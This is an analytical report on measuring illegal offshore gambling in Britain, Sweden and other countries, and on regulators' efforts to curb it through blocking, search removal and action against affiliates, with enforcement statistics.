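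Surveys avoid the VPN problem, but players often don't know whether a site is licensed. The Gambling Commission therefore built an index from a set of statements that people agree or disagree with, and added it to its national gambling survey. From the first results, Halvorsen (2026), in *UKGC*, estimates that 1% of British adults, or about 550,000 people, and 4% of online gamblers used illegal sites in the past year. If those 550,000 people made all of the 20 million visits estimated for July 2025, they averaged 36 visits each that month. A small group of very frequent players could account for that, but the survey may also be missing people, or the traffic estimates may be too high.

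*Gambling Commission Illegal Gambling Index Sets First Baseline* (Tupikova, 2026) reports the objection that the share of people who gamble on unlicensed sites doesn't measure how much money those sites take. This is supported by figures from Sweden, where the share of players who use unlicensed sites differs from the share of gambling money that goes to them.

### Industry estimates and who paid for them

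Industry figures for Britain are much higher. The Betting and Gaming Council, which represents licensed companies, estimates that 1.5 million people stake about £10 billion a year on unlicensed sites, according to PoliticsHome's *The illegal gambling market*, which is partner content. An earlier piece of partner content, PoliticsHome's *Shock new study reveals 1.5m Brits stake up to £4.3bn*, gave the same number of people but less than half the money, including £1.6 billion bet in underground venues.

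Both sums are stakes, which are much larger than what players lose. If online slots return 95% of stakes as winnings, £10 billion in stakes means £500 million in losses. Comparing the £10 billion with licensed companies' revenue, which is stakes minus winnings, would greatly overstate the unlicensed share.

One industry estimate for Sweden depends on how "I don't know" answers are counted. In 2023, BOS, a trade association for online gambling companies, commissioned a survey that asked people whether the site of their last bet had a Swedish licence. It counted "I don't know" as no, which gave a channelisation rate (the share of gambling on licensed sites) of 77%. Counting those answers as yes gives 85%. In the regulator's own survey, most people who did not know had used licensed sites, which supports the second method.

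The betting company ATG used web traffic to estimate channelisation, the share of gambling that takes place on licensed sites. It assumed that a visit to an unlicensed site brings in 10 or 20 times as much money as a visit to a licensed one, which gave rates of 83% and 70% for online gambling in the third quarter of 2023. Both rates follow if unlicensed sites received only about 2% of visits, so almost all of the unlicensed market in ATG's estimate comes from the multiplier. The regulator found no support for the assumption, and the ratio in its survey was at most about 6.

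| Country | Estimate | Who paid | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Regulator, 2024 | State | A visit is worth the same on any site (traffic half) | 85% of money licensed |
| Sweden | BOS, 2023 | Trade association | People who don't know used unlicensed sites | 77% of money licensed |
| Sweden | ATG, 2023 | Betting company | An unlicensed visit is worth 10 or 20 licensed ones | 83% or 70% of money licensed |
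| Britain | Gambling Commission, 2026 | State | Answers to a set of statements reveal illegal use | 1% of adults |
| Britain | Betting and Gaming Council, 2026 | Trade association | Not stated | 1.5 million people, £10 billion staked |

### Which figures can be compared over time

*Uncertainties in measuring offshore gambling* (Marionneau, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 reports on Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, 11 of them paid for by the gambling industry. The industry-funded reports tended to give higher estimates of the unlicensed market, although the gap was often small. For Sweden in 2020, leaving out ATG's traffic analysis, the average estimate of the licensed share of gambling (the channelisation rate) was 85% in government-funded reports and 83% in industry-funded ones.

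Of the 24 reports that estimated the rate by money, 19 used data from H2 Gambling Capital, the consultancy behind the Australian figure that half of offshore customers were on BetStop. H2 publishes no margins of error and revises past years without explaining why. Its estimate of the Nordic offshore market for 2023 fell from more than €1.3 billion to less than €1 billion within months. Government reports that quote H2 aren't updated when it revises its estimates, so two reports can give different H2 figures for the same year. During the period that Marionneau and colleagues examined, H2 also left out operators based outside the EU, which made its channelisation rates too high.

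Figures from different sources therefore can't be joined into one trend. It is safer to use a series that one organisation produced at one time with one method, such as H2's figures for Denmark, where the licensed share of online gambling rose from 60% in 2012 to 85% in 2019. The British traffic series can also show the direction of change, though VPN use may make it less reliable after July 2025.

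Sweden's official estimate of the share of gambling on licensed sites was 86% for 2023, 85% for 2024 and a reported 84% for 2025. These one-point changes are too small to show a real decline, because the margins of error for 2024 run from 79% to 95% in the survey and from 72% to 89% in the traffic estimate. The regulator also stopped using H2's data and figures from makers of gambling software between the first two reports.

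A falling rate doesn't necessarily mean that unlicensed gambling is growing. Finland's rate dropped quickly after 2019, and Marionneau and colleagues traced this to a shrinking licensed market. Total gambling can fall even when unlicensed gambling grows. For example, if licensed spending falls from 85 to 68 and unlicensed spending rises from 15 to 18, the rate falls from 85% to 79%, while total spending falls from 100 to 86. A regulator therefore needs to know the amounts spent on licensed and unlicensed sites as well as the rate.

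Bank records could provide estimates of how much gambling takes place on unlicensed sites. The Swedish regulator decided against using them because payments often pass through intermediaries and banks do not consistently label them as gambling. Marionneau and colleagues nevertheless recommend bank records as a check on other methods.

### Why players say they go offshore

In the Swedish survey, 71 people gave one or more reasons for gambling with companies that had no Swedish licence. The most common answer, from 35%, was that they had no particular reason. Better odds were a reason for 23%, being or having been on Spelpaus for 21%, and better bonuses for 15%. The gap between odds and Spelpaus is about one person, so their order means little. Only 6% said that licensed companies had limited their betting, and 3% had reached a gambling limit.

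The trade-press report *Gambling Commission* (2026) reports that Commission research published in October 2026 found self-exclusion and wariness of data checks to be among the main reasons people turn to illegal sites. Self-exclusion was a less important factor in the earlier British survey by Yonder. Such surveys cover few people, and those who have excluded themselves may not want to admit why they are gambling again.

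A higher channelisation rate is the wrong goal for excluded people. The Swedish Gambling Authority says in its report on the unlicensed market that not all such gambling should move to licensed operators, and gives people on the Spelpaus register as an example. The register is meant to stop them gambling, and a licensed site that lets them gamble is breaking the rules.

In a Finnish population study that Marionneau and colleagues cite, 98% of people who gambled offshore had also gambled on licensed sites, where they spent 37% of their gambling money. Someone with accounts on both kinds of site can shift money between them without looking for a new site, so it is plausible that new limits on licensed sites would move some spending offshore.

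### Do strict rules and taxes push players offshore?

Licensed companies argue that higher gambling taxes push players to unlicensed sites, and the British government has accepted part of the argument. Its account of the 2025 Budget's gambling tax rises mentioned a risk that players would move to the illegal market, as the Gambling Commission reminded the industry in April 2026.

The best support for the claim comes from countries that leave popular products out of the legal market or reserve them for a monopoly. Marionneau and colleagues found lower channelisation rates under monopolies than under licensing. In Sweden, H2's estimate of online channelisation rose from 36% in 2018 to 87% in 2019, when licensing began. Some of that rise happened without gamblers changing sites, because foreign companies could take a licence and keep their existing Swedish customers.

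There is weaker evidence that tighter rules within a legal market have the same effect. In Finland, the licensed share of online gambling fell from 56% in 2021 to an estimated 51% in 2024, according to a series based on H2 data. But the share of Finns who reported gambling offshore was 5.5% in 2022, 5.1% in 2023 and 5.4% in 2024, which suggests that they were not moving offshore in greater numbers. Those who already gambled offshore might have spent more there, although the sums that Marionneau and colleagues examined suggest that the licensed share fell mainly because the licensed market shrank. In Norway, which kept its monopoly, the licensed share rose after 2021 because the offshore market shrank.

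Britain limited stakes on online slots to £5 a spin in April 2025, and to £2 for people under 25 in May. Estimated time on unlicensed sites fell from 191 million minutes in March to 116 million in June, then rose to 152 million in July. The period is short, the margins of error are wide, and other things may have lowered the figures, but there was no rush to unlicensed sites in the first three months. Sweden raised its gambling tax from 18% to 22% of turnover in July 2024. The official estimate of the share of gambling on licensed sites was one point lower that year, a change far smaller than the margin of error.

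The Netherlands and Germany, which the industry often cites, are hard to use as tests of whether stricter rules push gamblers offshore. Since October 2024, licensed Dutch operators have had to check whether customers can afford large deposits. The Dutch regulator estimates the share of gambling money that goes to licensed sites from how often people search for gambling sites, combined with data from licensed operators and known illegal ones. The deposit checks were meant to reduce licensed spending, so a fall in that share would not show that anyone had gone offshore. The regulator's other measure, a consumer panel that tracks which sites people use, is a better test. Germany legalised online slots nationwide in July 2021 with limits of €1 a spin on stakes and €1,000 a month on deposits, so it had no earlier, looser licensed market to compare with the strict one.

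The recent British tax rises have not yet been tested in the same way, because the traffic series ends two months before the duty on online casino games went up in April 2026, and there is no earlier figure to compare with the Commission's 1% survey figure.

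## Blocking unlicensed websites

Because an offshore operator has no duty to check an exclusion register, regulators often try to block players from reaching its website instead. They can press the operator to refuse visitors from the country, the registrar that sold the site's domain (its web address) to suspend it, and the host whose computers run the site to take it down. They can also press the player's internet provider to refuse to connect to the site. Britain has relied on operators, registrars and hosts, while Australia and many European countries also turn to internet providers.

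### From notice to suspension in Britain

When staff at the Gambling Commission find an unlicensed site that is open to British players, they send its operator a cease-and-desist notice. The operator then has 48 hours, down from 14 days, to geo-block Britain or otherwise keep British customers out. The notice warns that staff may deposit money and gamble on the site from a British internet address, which would prove that the operator was breaking the law. The Commission can prosecute, but it usually concentrates on making the site harder to reach.

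The Commission then writes to the registrar and the host to say that the site is illegal. Depending on their policies, they may suspend the site for 90 days, for longer, or indefinitely. The Commission also reports the site's pages to search engines. Staff later check whether the site has reopened to British players and, if it has, repeat the process.

Operators respond differently to Gambling Commission notices. In November 2024, the Commission found sites that converted users' in-game currency from an online platform popular with children into gambling credits. The operators ignored the Commission's notices, but the registrars suspended the domains after seeing its evidence. Another site, which offered gambling with a different game's currency, geo-blocked Britain after receiving a notice and has remained closed to British players.

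### What notices and referrals lead to

The table below combines quarterly counts from the Gambling Commission's *Activity to tackle unlicensed gambling and outcomes* with earlier counts from the Commission's October 2025 report on disrupting illegal gambling. Both ratios are outcomes divided by actions.

| Quarter | Notices to operators | Sites that geo-blocked Britain | Geo-blocks per 100 notices | Referrals to registrars and hosts | Suspensions and removals | Suspensions per 100 referrals |
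|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2024 | 113 | 37 | 33 | 113 | 18 | 16 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 83 | 77 | 93 | 80 | 7 | 9 |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 129 | 66 | 51 | 105 | 12 | 11 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 145 | 108 | 74 | 147 | 22 | 15 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 150 | 63 | 42 | 144 | 20 | 14 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 101 | 30 | 30 | 85 | 8 | 9 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 98 | 27 | 28 | 66 | 3 | 5 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 217 | 27 | 12 | 103 | 14 | 14 |
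| Jul–Sep 2026 | 546 | 25 | 5 | 373 | 7 | 2 |

These ratios are only rough success rates, because a site may geo-block Britain in the quarter after its operator received the notice, and one operator may run several sites. But delay can't explain the fall in the ratio. Even if all 25 geo-blocks in July to September 2026 resulted from the 217 notices of the quarter before, the ratio would be 12 per 100, against 74 in the spring of 2025. The Commission sent more than five times as many notices in that last quarter as in January to March, but slightly fewer sites geo-blocked Britain.

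The Commission hasn't explained the drop. The operators most willing to obey a letter may have done so already, leaving those who ignore letters. The Commission may also be contacting many more small sites, or new copies of sites it has dealt with before. It has been writing software to collect data from sites for its removal requests, which may have helped it find more sites. To separate these explanations, it would have to publish how many notices went to operators it had never contacted.

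Registrars and hosts were less responsive than operators in every quarter but one, partly because of where they are based. British companies usually suspend criminal sites voluntarily, according to a UK government factsheet, but most registrars and registries (which manage all domains with a given ending, such as .uk) are abroad and want a court order first. Until recently the Commission could not get one. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, created orders to suspend domains and IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet (Nominet, *UK Crime and Policing Act*). Commission officers have been able to apply for these orders since 30 November (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Domain and IP Suspension Powers Take Effect*).

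The new British court orders should help with registrars that would cooperate if they had one. A registrar that doesn't recognise British orders can still refuse, and an operator that loses one domain can buy another.

### How far visits fall after a block

In its October 2025 report, the Gambling Commission compared estimated use of about 160 sites in the month before it acted against each one with the monthly average for the three months after. Use fell by 32% on average. It fell by 91% for the eight sites that registrars had blocked and by 60% for the 53 sites that had geo-blocked Britain.

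These figures probably overstate the effect on gambling. The Commission did not compare these sites with similar ones it had left alone, and it prioritizes the sites it thinks pose the biggest risk. If it tends to act when a site is unusually busy, use would often have fallen anyway. It also applied several measures to some sites, so the measured effect of one may include the effect of another.

The most serious problem is that the method tracks web addresses rather than players. Suppose a site has 1,000 British players, its registrar suspends the domain, and 600 of them move to a copy at a new address. The Commission would record a 100% fall at the old address, although only 40% of the players had stopped using the site. The 91% figure therefore shows that suspension closes an address very effectively, but it does not show how many people stopped gambling.

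The 60% figure for geo-blocking is surprisingly low, since a working geo-block should turn away nearly everyone who appears to be in Britain. Players who use a VPN can't account for the remaining visits, because the traffic data mostly miss them. Some of those visits may come from people who saw only a refusal message, and some operators may have quietly reopened to British players. The Gambling Commission has since taken the figures off its website and says it can't always isolate the impact of a single measure.

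In April to June 2025, notices to operators reduced use of unlicensed sites more on average than referrals to registrars and hosts did, because the notices succeeded far more often. Of the notices, 74% led to a geo-block that cut use by 60%, an average cut of about 45% for each notice. Only 15% of referrals led to a suspension, which cut use by 91%, an average of about 14% for each referral. By July to September 2026, the same calculation gives about 3% for each notice and 2% for each referral. These averages assume that each notice concerns one site and that the measured falls in use are right.

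An earlier claim has a similar weakness. The law firm Harris Hagan quotes Andrew Rhodes, speaking as head of the Commission, crediting the regulator's enforcement with a 46% reduction in traffic to the largest illegal sites. That figure would not count players who moved to smaller sites.

### Why blocked sites come back

Domain churn is the practice of moving a blocked site to new web addresses, often with several copies running at once. The Gambling Commission reported in 2025 that illegal operators had begun to rotate domains and embed gambling inside unrelated websites, and took this as a sign that its work was having an effect. That may well be true, but these tactics also reduce the effect.

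One gambling brand can use many web addresses. ACMA's *Action on interactive gambling and gambling advertising* (2026) lists 187 addresses that the Australian regulator had internet providers block from April to June 2026, and at least 22 of them were for a single brand.

New addresses cost operators very little compared with what players lose. An ordinary domain costs roughly A$20 a year. If ACMA blocked 187 addresses every quarter, or about 750 a year, operators could replace them all for about A$15,000. H2's disputed estimate puts the Australian offshore market at A$3.9 billion a year. Even if the true figure were a hundredth of that, the new domains would cost less than 0.05% of the operators' revenue.

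The larger cost to a blocked operator is the loss of players who don't follow the site to its new address. An operator can contact its existing customers to tell them where the site has gone. New customers usually arrive through search results or affiliate links, which stop working until someone updates them. The operator therefore loses more new customers than existing ones, and a block gives more protection to a self-excluded person who has never used an offshore site than to one who already has an account with one.

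How long a brand stays reachable depends on how quickly each side acts:

share of time reachable = days an address stays open ÷ (days it stays open + days until players have the next address)

If a regulator takes 30 days to find and block each address, and players have the new one a day later, they can reach the site 97% of the time. Cutting the 30 days to five lowers this to 83%. But if the operator runs copies in parallel, opening the next address before the current one is blocked, players can reach the site all the time, however fast the regulator works. The regulator can prevent this only by finding and blocking all the copies together.

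ACMA has been blocking more addresses per investigation. Its *Action on interactive gambling* (2025) records 71 blocked addresses and 29 completed investigations for July to September 2025, or about 2.4 addresses per investigation. According to ACMA, the ratio was 4.4 in January to March 2026 (109 addresses and 25 investigations) and 6.2 in the following quarter. This doesn't prove that sites are changing addresses more often, because ACMA had decided to put more effort into the most harmful sites that evade its blocks.

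Thailand's count has risen much faster. *Thailand Blocked 945,075 Gambling URLs in Fiscal 2026* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the country's digital ministry blocked 945,075 gambling addresses in the year to September 2026, up from 62,213 two years earlier. The ministry found most of the latest year's addresses with AI-assisted monitoring, so better detection may explain much of the increase. Blocking totals mainly measure how many addresses a regulator has found, so they can rise whether illegal gambling is growing or shrinking.

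Some new addresses are meant to look legal. In October 2026, the Dutch regulator had 26 sites taken down. Nearly all of them copied licensed brands and sent visitors to illegal casinos (Tupikova, 2026, *KSA Has 26 Cloned .co.nl Gambling Sites Taken Down*). Removing these sites helps players who would have chosen a licensed operator.

### Orders to internet providers

The cheapest and most common way for an internet provider to block a site is through the lookup system that turns a web address into the number of the computer hosting the site. The provider stops answering lookups for the listed address, or sends the visitor to a warning page. It can also refuse all traffic to that computer, but this can cut off legal sites hosted on the same machine. Inspecting traffic for particular pages is more precise, but it is expensive, intrusive and difficult when the connection is encrypted.

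Australia's regulator asks internet providers to block sites under section 313 of the Telecommunications Act 1997, according to Winston (2026) in *The ACMA blocks 8 new illegal online gambling websites*, and it does not need a court order. Since the first request in November 2019, providers had blocked 481 sites by May 2022 (ACMA, 2022) and 1,751 by 2026 (ACMA, *Latest illegal online gambling websites blocked*, 2026).

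Over the same period, ACMA's count of illegal services that had left the Australian market rose much more slowly. It was more than 160 in May 2022, about five years after ACMA began enforcing stricter rules, and more than 230 in June 2026. Departures fell from roughly 33 a year to 17 while blocking accelerated. The British figures on geo-blocking follow the same pattern, which suggests that the operators easiest to persuade leave early.

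ACMA would rather have registrars or hosts remove a site than have internet providers block it. According to its report on 2024–25 (ACMA, 2025), removing a domain also stops people who use a VPN from reaching the site, and saves the time and cost of a blocking request. ACMA said that registrars and hosts had acted on its reports in most cases, a far better result than the British one. But it gave no numbers, and it described dealings with only some of these companies, possibly the more cooperative ones.

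European countries differ mainly in who can order a block. Since 2006, Italy has made internet providers block the sites on an official list. The Danish regulator has to go to court. The French regulator did too until 2022, when a new law let it issue orders itself, and Norway's regulator gained a similar power in 2025. Going through a court takes longer, which gives operators more time to move, but the court checks that the listed sites are illegal.

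Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in March 2025 that the country's gambling treaty did not let the regulator order internet access providers to block sites, because providers only carry the traffic and aren't responsible for its content. That left the regulator to act against operators and hosts. In Canada, a Quebec court struck down the province's blocking law as unconstitutional in 2018. A country that wants internet providers to block sites therefore needs a law that covers them explicitly and can survive a constitutional challenge.

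Internet providers may not comply even where the law is clear. In September 2026, Slovakia's regulator said that some were "systematically" avoiding their duty to block its list of more than 1,000 sites, and warned them of fines of €500,000 (Tupikova, 2026, *Slovakia's Regulator Warns Internet Providers of €500,000 Fines for Not Blocking*). In a study of Greek providers published in 2015, one blocked only 22% of the listed addresses, while others blocked up to 100%. Officials updated the Greek list by hand, and it contained duplicates, expired addresses and sites unrelated to gambling.

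Those tests measured whether providers carried out the blocks. Few researchers have studied whether blocking reduces gambling, and comparisons over time don't settle the question. Denmark began licensing private operators under the same law that allowed blocking, so either could explain the rise in its licensed share after 2012. In Norway, the offshore market was shrinking before the regulator could order blocks. In Australia, Blask, a company that sells gambling market data, found that offshore demand grew through 2023 and 2024, peaked in April 2025 and then fell sharply. ACMA had been blocking sites throughout, so blocking alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

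### Which players a block stops

Blocking works best on people who have little reason to persist, such as the Swedish players who had no particular reason for using unlicensed companies. A warning page can send them back to a licensed site and inform the many players who don't know which sites are licensed. Greek and Cypriot users often saw an unexplained error message, which does neither.

A block can also help someone who gambles on impulse, because the urge may pass before they find a working site. This is the best argument for blocking as a way to protect self-excluded people, since many of them want to stop but give in at particular moments. No study has measured how often a block has this effect.

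Blocking does much less to stop people who have decided to gamble offshore. They may already have an account and receive each new address from the operator, or they may use a VPN. Blocking a website also doesn't affect gambling inside apps and messaging services. People who breach their exclusion tend to have more serious gambling problems than those who don't, so the excluded people who most need protection are often the hardest to stop.

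A regulator can make it more tiring for players to keep looking for unlicensed sites by quickly blocking many copies of a site at once. But a national block applies to everyone, including players who never joined a self-exclusion register.

### Blocking software on the player's own device

Gambling-blocking software can avoid this problem because each user chooses to install it. The main example in Britain is Gamban, which blocks gambling sites and apps worldwide on a person's phone or computer for six months to five years. It blocks sites whether or not they are licensed, so it covers the unlicensed ones that the Gamstop register can't reach. The maker still has to add new addresses as operators move, but it doesn't need to send notices or wait for a registrar.

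GamCare's 2026 evaluation of Talk Ban Stop, the joint programme that includes Gamban, drew on a survey of 1,767 Gamban users and a one-hour online discussion with 55 people who had used at least one part of the programme. In the discussion group, 68% said using more than one part had made it "much easier" to gamble less, and another 20% said a bit easier. Participants said the extra effort needed to gamble interrupted them when they felt an urge. Some described gambling as "impossible" with all the barriers in place.

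The evaluation gives only weak evidence of how much the software contributes. If everyone in the group answered, 68% is about 37 people. The researchers recruited them through GamCare and Gamban, which probably left out many who had given up on the programme. They also asked about the software, Gamstop and GamCare's helpline advisers in combination, so the answers don't isolate the software's effect. Of the surveyed Gamban users, 81% had also registered with Gamstop. The researchers had no comparison group, and nobody checked the answers against bank records.

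Some of the same participants said they could still gamble on offshore sites, with cryptocurrency or in physical venues. Others had trouble installing the software on their devices, or thought it was too easy to remove. Installation puts some people off before they are protected. In the most recent year, helpline advisers sent out 12,207 links to a free licence, and 7,144 people (59%) used them to sign up, down from 71% two years earlier.

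A barrier that someone chose differs from an imposed one mainly because that person partly wants it to work. People who install blocking software decide, at a calm moment, against something they expect to want later. They may be glad afterwards if it delays them for an hour, and they have a reason to report a gap or install it on a second device. Someone who never asked for the barrier has no such reason and experiences the delay only as an obstacle. Finding a way round it once makes the next time easier.

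Blocking software that people choose to install protects only those who want protection, and they can change their minds and buy another phone. It raises fewer objections about censorship than a national block, because nobody else loses access. But its users are unusually motivated to stop gambling, so a regulator can't assume it would work as well if the law required it on everyone's phone.

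## Removing search results and advertising for unlicensed sites

A self-excluded person who has never used an unlicensed site usually finds one through a search result, an advertisement or somebody's recommendation. Regulators can try to get the search results and advertisements removed, as well as blocking the sites. The companies that carry them, such as Google and Meta, have staff and revenue in the countries concerned, while most offshore operators don't.

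### How excluded players find unlicensed sites

In its December 2024 survey of 2,046 online gamblers for the Gambling Commission, Yonder asked people who appeared to have used unlicensed sites how they had found them. Social media was the most common answer (30%), and Facebook alone accounted for 14%. The other answers were search engines (23%), sites they had used before (19%), word of mouth (16%), influencers (10%) and direct marketing, such as emails (9%). Some people gave more than one answer.

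Among those who had ever joined Gamstop, 55% named social media. The Commission saw this as a possible sign that advertisers were targeting them, but there are other explanations. The social media total includes messaging apps, where gamblers recommend sites to each other in private groups. Younger people also named social media more often than average (41% of those aged 18 to 24).

The 55% is also imprecise. The Commission doesn't say how many people the figure is based on, but Yonder counted only 117 respondents as having used unlicensed sites in the previous four weeks. If 40 of them had joined Gamstop, chance alone could move the figure by 15 percentage points in either direction. For some questions Yonder used a broader group of 668 people who had shown signs of using such sites. But 52% of that group said they had used only licensed sites in the past four weeks, so some might have been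 describing how they found a legal site.

In 2024, Yonder also held two online discussion groups with four women and three men who had used unlicensed sites while on Gamstop. All had done so at least a year earlier and belonged to gambling support groups. According to the Gambling Commission, they described search engines as the main way they found the sites. In the survey from the same project, 35% of the 127 people who had ever used unlicensed sites had found them through a search engine. Seven people are too few to show which route is most common, but they could describe what happened after they searched.

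The Gambling Commission describes a 50-year-old woman, whom it calls Harriet, whose daughter had helped her join Gamstop. With two months of her exclusion left, she wanted to gamble immediately, so she searched for a site that would let her and clicked the first links. Other sites then began emailing her, advertising themselves as not on Gamstop, and she used those too. Some miscalculated her winnings, so she started taking screenshots as proof. She has since changed her phone number and email address several times, but she still receives the marketing.

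Other participants described the same urgency. One man wanted "someone who would take my money right now", and a woman said she hadn't thought about whether the sites were licensed. Participants said advertisements could start them gambling again with little thought, and that the compulsion often outweighed the risk of losing their deposit. Looking back, they called the market predatory. One man said the companies were "deliberately targeting people who have self-excluded". A woman one of them had contacted said it was as if someone had "reached into my new life".

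Unlicensed operators can't look people up on Gamstop, but they can find them by advertising a site as outside the register. These advertisements mainly interest people on the register, so anyone who responds has probably self-excluded. Once they have given the site an email address or phone number, the operator can contact them again or pass on their details. That would explain why Harriet's emails began after her first search, although the Commission didn't trace where the senders got her address.

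### How affiliates earn money from excluded players

A search for somewhere to gamble often leads to a comparison page, usually owned by an affiliate that operators pay to send them players. Influencers who share sign-up links can also be affiliates. In Yonder's first survey, 20% of people who had used unlicensed sites named affiliate websites as a source, but affiliates probably played a part in many of the other sources too.

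Operators usually pay affiliates a fixed fee for each new player who deposits money, a share of the player's losses, or both. A code in the link identifies which affiliate sent the player. At a fixed fee of £100, an affiliate earns the same from a player who loses £200 as from one who loses £5,000. At 30% of losses, it earns £60 from the first and £1,500 from the second. An affiliate paid a share of losses therefore makes most of its money from the heaviest losers.

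Most users of unlicensed sites also gamble on licensed ones, but the Gambling Commission found that self-excluders are the exception. Licensed companies must refuse them, so they may do all their online gambling on unlicensed sites, which makes them valuable customers. An affiliate that advertises a site as outside the register offers them something no licensed competitor can.

Mentioning the British self-exclusion register also gives the regulator evidence against an affiliate. Section 330 of Britain's Gambling Act 2005 makes advertising unlawful gambling an offence, so an affiliate can break the law without taking a bet. An offshore operator might argue that British players came to its site uninvited, but an affiliate whose page mentions the register can hardly claim it was writing for anyone else.

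Affiliates are fairly easy to find because their pages have to appear in search results. The Gambling Commission's *Illegal Gambling Website Identification Tool* automates the Commission's web searches, and an affiliate that hides from these searches also hides from many of its customers. An affiliate that moves to a new address has to regain its place in the results.

Some affiliates are still hard to punish. Tim Miller, an executive director of the Commission, said in a January 2026 speech that taking an affiliate based in Curaçao through the British courts would not always be practical. He instead urged licensed companies to stop working with affiliates that also send players to unlicensed sites (Miller, 2026, *ICE Barcelona 2026*). This could work on affiliates that earn much of their income from licensed companies, but not on those that advertise only unlicensed sites.

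Some promoters of unlicensed casinos try to look trustworthy by using the names and photographs of gambling-harm academics. *Casino Sites Hijack Gambling Harm Experts' Identities* (2026) reports that the Guardian found 28 websites doing this, affecting at least six British academics. Someone who looks up one of these researchers for advice could end up on a page advertising the sites they are trying to avoid.

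### Removing sites from search results

The Commission sends all the addresses of an unlicensed site to Google and Bing, whether or not the site's registrar or host has acted. It also has an arrangement with Yahoo. The three search engines handle about 97% of British searches, according to *Confronting the threat* (Pierce, 2025), a post by the Commission's director of enforcement. A site removed by a search engine no longer appears in that engine's results in Britain, but it stays online for anyone who already has the address.

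The Gambling Commission publishes the number of sites and the number of addresses that it refers to search engines.

| Quarter | Sites referred | Sites removed | Addresses referred | Addresses removed | Addresses referred per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 321 | 214 | 32,608 | 25,431 | 102 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 272 | 246 | 117,711 | 63,530 | 433 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 123 | 167 | 117,645 | 118,814 | 956 |
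| Jan–Mar 2026 | 226 | 152 | 70,308 | 58,820 | 311 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 366 | 276 | 147,721 | 19,678 | 404 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 1,835 | 1,339 | 7,677,211 | 3,019,291 | 4,184 |

In this table, a site is a whole website, and an address leads to a single page on it. An online casino can have a page for each of several thousand games, plus pages about bonuses and payments, and the same page may exist at several addresses. Search engines may remove a site in a later quarter than the Commission refers it, which is probably why they removed more sites than the Commission referred in October to December 2025.

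Between the last two quarters, the number of addresses referred rose 52-fold but the number of sites rose only fivefold, so the number of addresses per site rose tenfold. The Commission had probably become better at collecting addresses automatically, since unlicensed casinos are unlikely to have become ten times larger in three months.

The number of web addresses removed from search results is a poor measure of how many players the removal affects. One page near the top of the results may bring in more players than 10,000 game pages that nobody opens, yet removing it adds only one to the count. Counting sites is better, though a casino with ten British visitors still counts the same as one with 100,000.

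From July to September 2026, search engines removed 73% of the sites referred to them but only 39% of the web addresses. The count of sites may therefore overstate how much they removed. Either the removed sites were smaller than average, or some of their pages were still in the results.

The Commission could produce a more useful figure by running the same searches every month and publishing the share of first-page results that lead to an unlicensed site, directly or through an affiliate. Its identification tool already does much of this. The share would fall only if unlicensed sites became harder to find, regardless of how many pages each site had.

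### Whether visits fell

The Gambling Commission's October 2025 report estimated that use of 80 sites fell by an average of 30% after Google removed them from its search results, and that use of 28 sites fell by 52% after Bing did the same.

Bing's removals can't explain most of that 52%. Google handles the great majority of British searches, so losing a place on Bing should reduce a site's visits far less than losing one on Google. The sites that Bing removed had probably lost their place on Google too, and some may have geo-blocked Britain. Other measures may also account for part of the 30% fall after Google's removals.

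A fall of about 30% is still plausible. In Yonder's two surveys, 23% and 35% of people who had used unlicensed sites had found them through search engines. If visits followed the same pattern, a site that disappeared from every search engine would lose a similar share. But a player may search once and then return directly many times, so search probably accounts for a smaller share of visits than of new players. The site would then lose visits slowly, as existing players left and fewer new ones arrived. The Commission's three-month comparison is too short to capture all of that loss.

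These figures, like those for blocking, measure what happens to sites, not players, who can click on the next result. Pierce acknowledges that removed sites often reappear and that action against one site often moves players elsewhere. The Gambling Commission says new sites constantly replace old ones, and the most-used sites change within months.

The national figures don't show a clear effect either. Search engines removed nearly twice as many addresses in October to December 2025 as in the previous quarter, but SBC News' *Gambling Commission data shows spike in UK black market VPN use* (2026) reports a slight rise in use starting that November. The rise might have been larger without the removals. The data also stop before the Commission began referring millions of addresses, so they can't show whether those referrals helped.

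Andrew Rhodes, then the Commission's chief executive, claimed only that removing search results made sites harder to find and slowed them down (Focus Gaming News, *UK Gambling Commission "tracking 1,000 illegal operators" marked for shutdown*), which is a fair reading of the evidence.

There is little evidence from other countries. Wong (2026) reports in *KVA flags Google search autocomplete link to illegal online casinos* that the KVA, which runs a quality mark for Dutch gambling affiliates, warned in September 2026 that Google's autocomplete suggestions were steering people towards illegal casinos. The KVA's members have an interest in the matter because they compete with unlicensed sites' affiliates for the same searches. But the warning identifies a real gap in this approach, because a search engine can remove a page from its results and still suggest the search that used to lead there.

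### Action against affiliates and on social media

The Commission also sends notices to advertisers and affiliates, and reports illegal gambling content to social media companies.

| Quarter | Notices to advertisers and affiliates | Sites or advertisements they removed | Addresses referred to social platforms | Addresses removed by platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 77 | 42 | 108 | 84 |
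| Jul–Sep 2025 | 66 | 21 | 128 | 61 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 53 | 18 | 114 | 84 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 51 | 7 | 106 | 48 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 73 | 12 | 33 | 22 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 169 | 19 | 110 | 39 |

Notices to advertisers and affiliates have become less effective, as have notices to operators. The Commission sent advertisers and affiliates 252 notices in the second half of 2024 and recorded 124 removals, or 49 for every 100 notices. In the first nine months of 2026, it sent 293 notices and recorded 38 removals, or 13 for every 100.

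Advertisers with something to lose in Britain are the most likely to comply, while anonymous affiliates abroad have much less reason to respond. In July 2025, the Commission learned that a football club appeared to have chosen an unlicensed casino as its shirt sponsor, and warned the club that advertising the casino could be an offence. The club acted immediately, and the casino's name did not appear when the season started.

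Notices may also reach only a small part of the market. Journal of Cyber Policy's *GAMSTOP Users and Underage Players Produce Nearly All Revenue for Illegal Gambling* (2025), a press release, refers to thousands of affiliates promoting hundreds of illegal operators. Its claim about revenue fits poorly with surveys in which few users of unlicensed sites gave Gamstop as a reason for using them, so its other numbers may be unreliable too. But if there are only 2,000 affiliates, the 169 notices in the busiest recent quarter reached at most about 8% of them.

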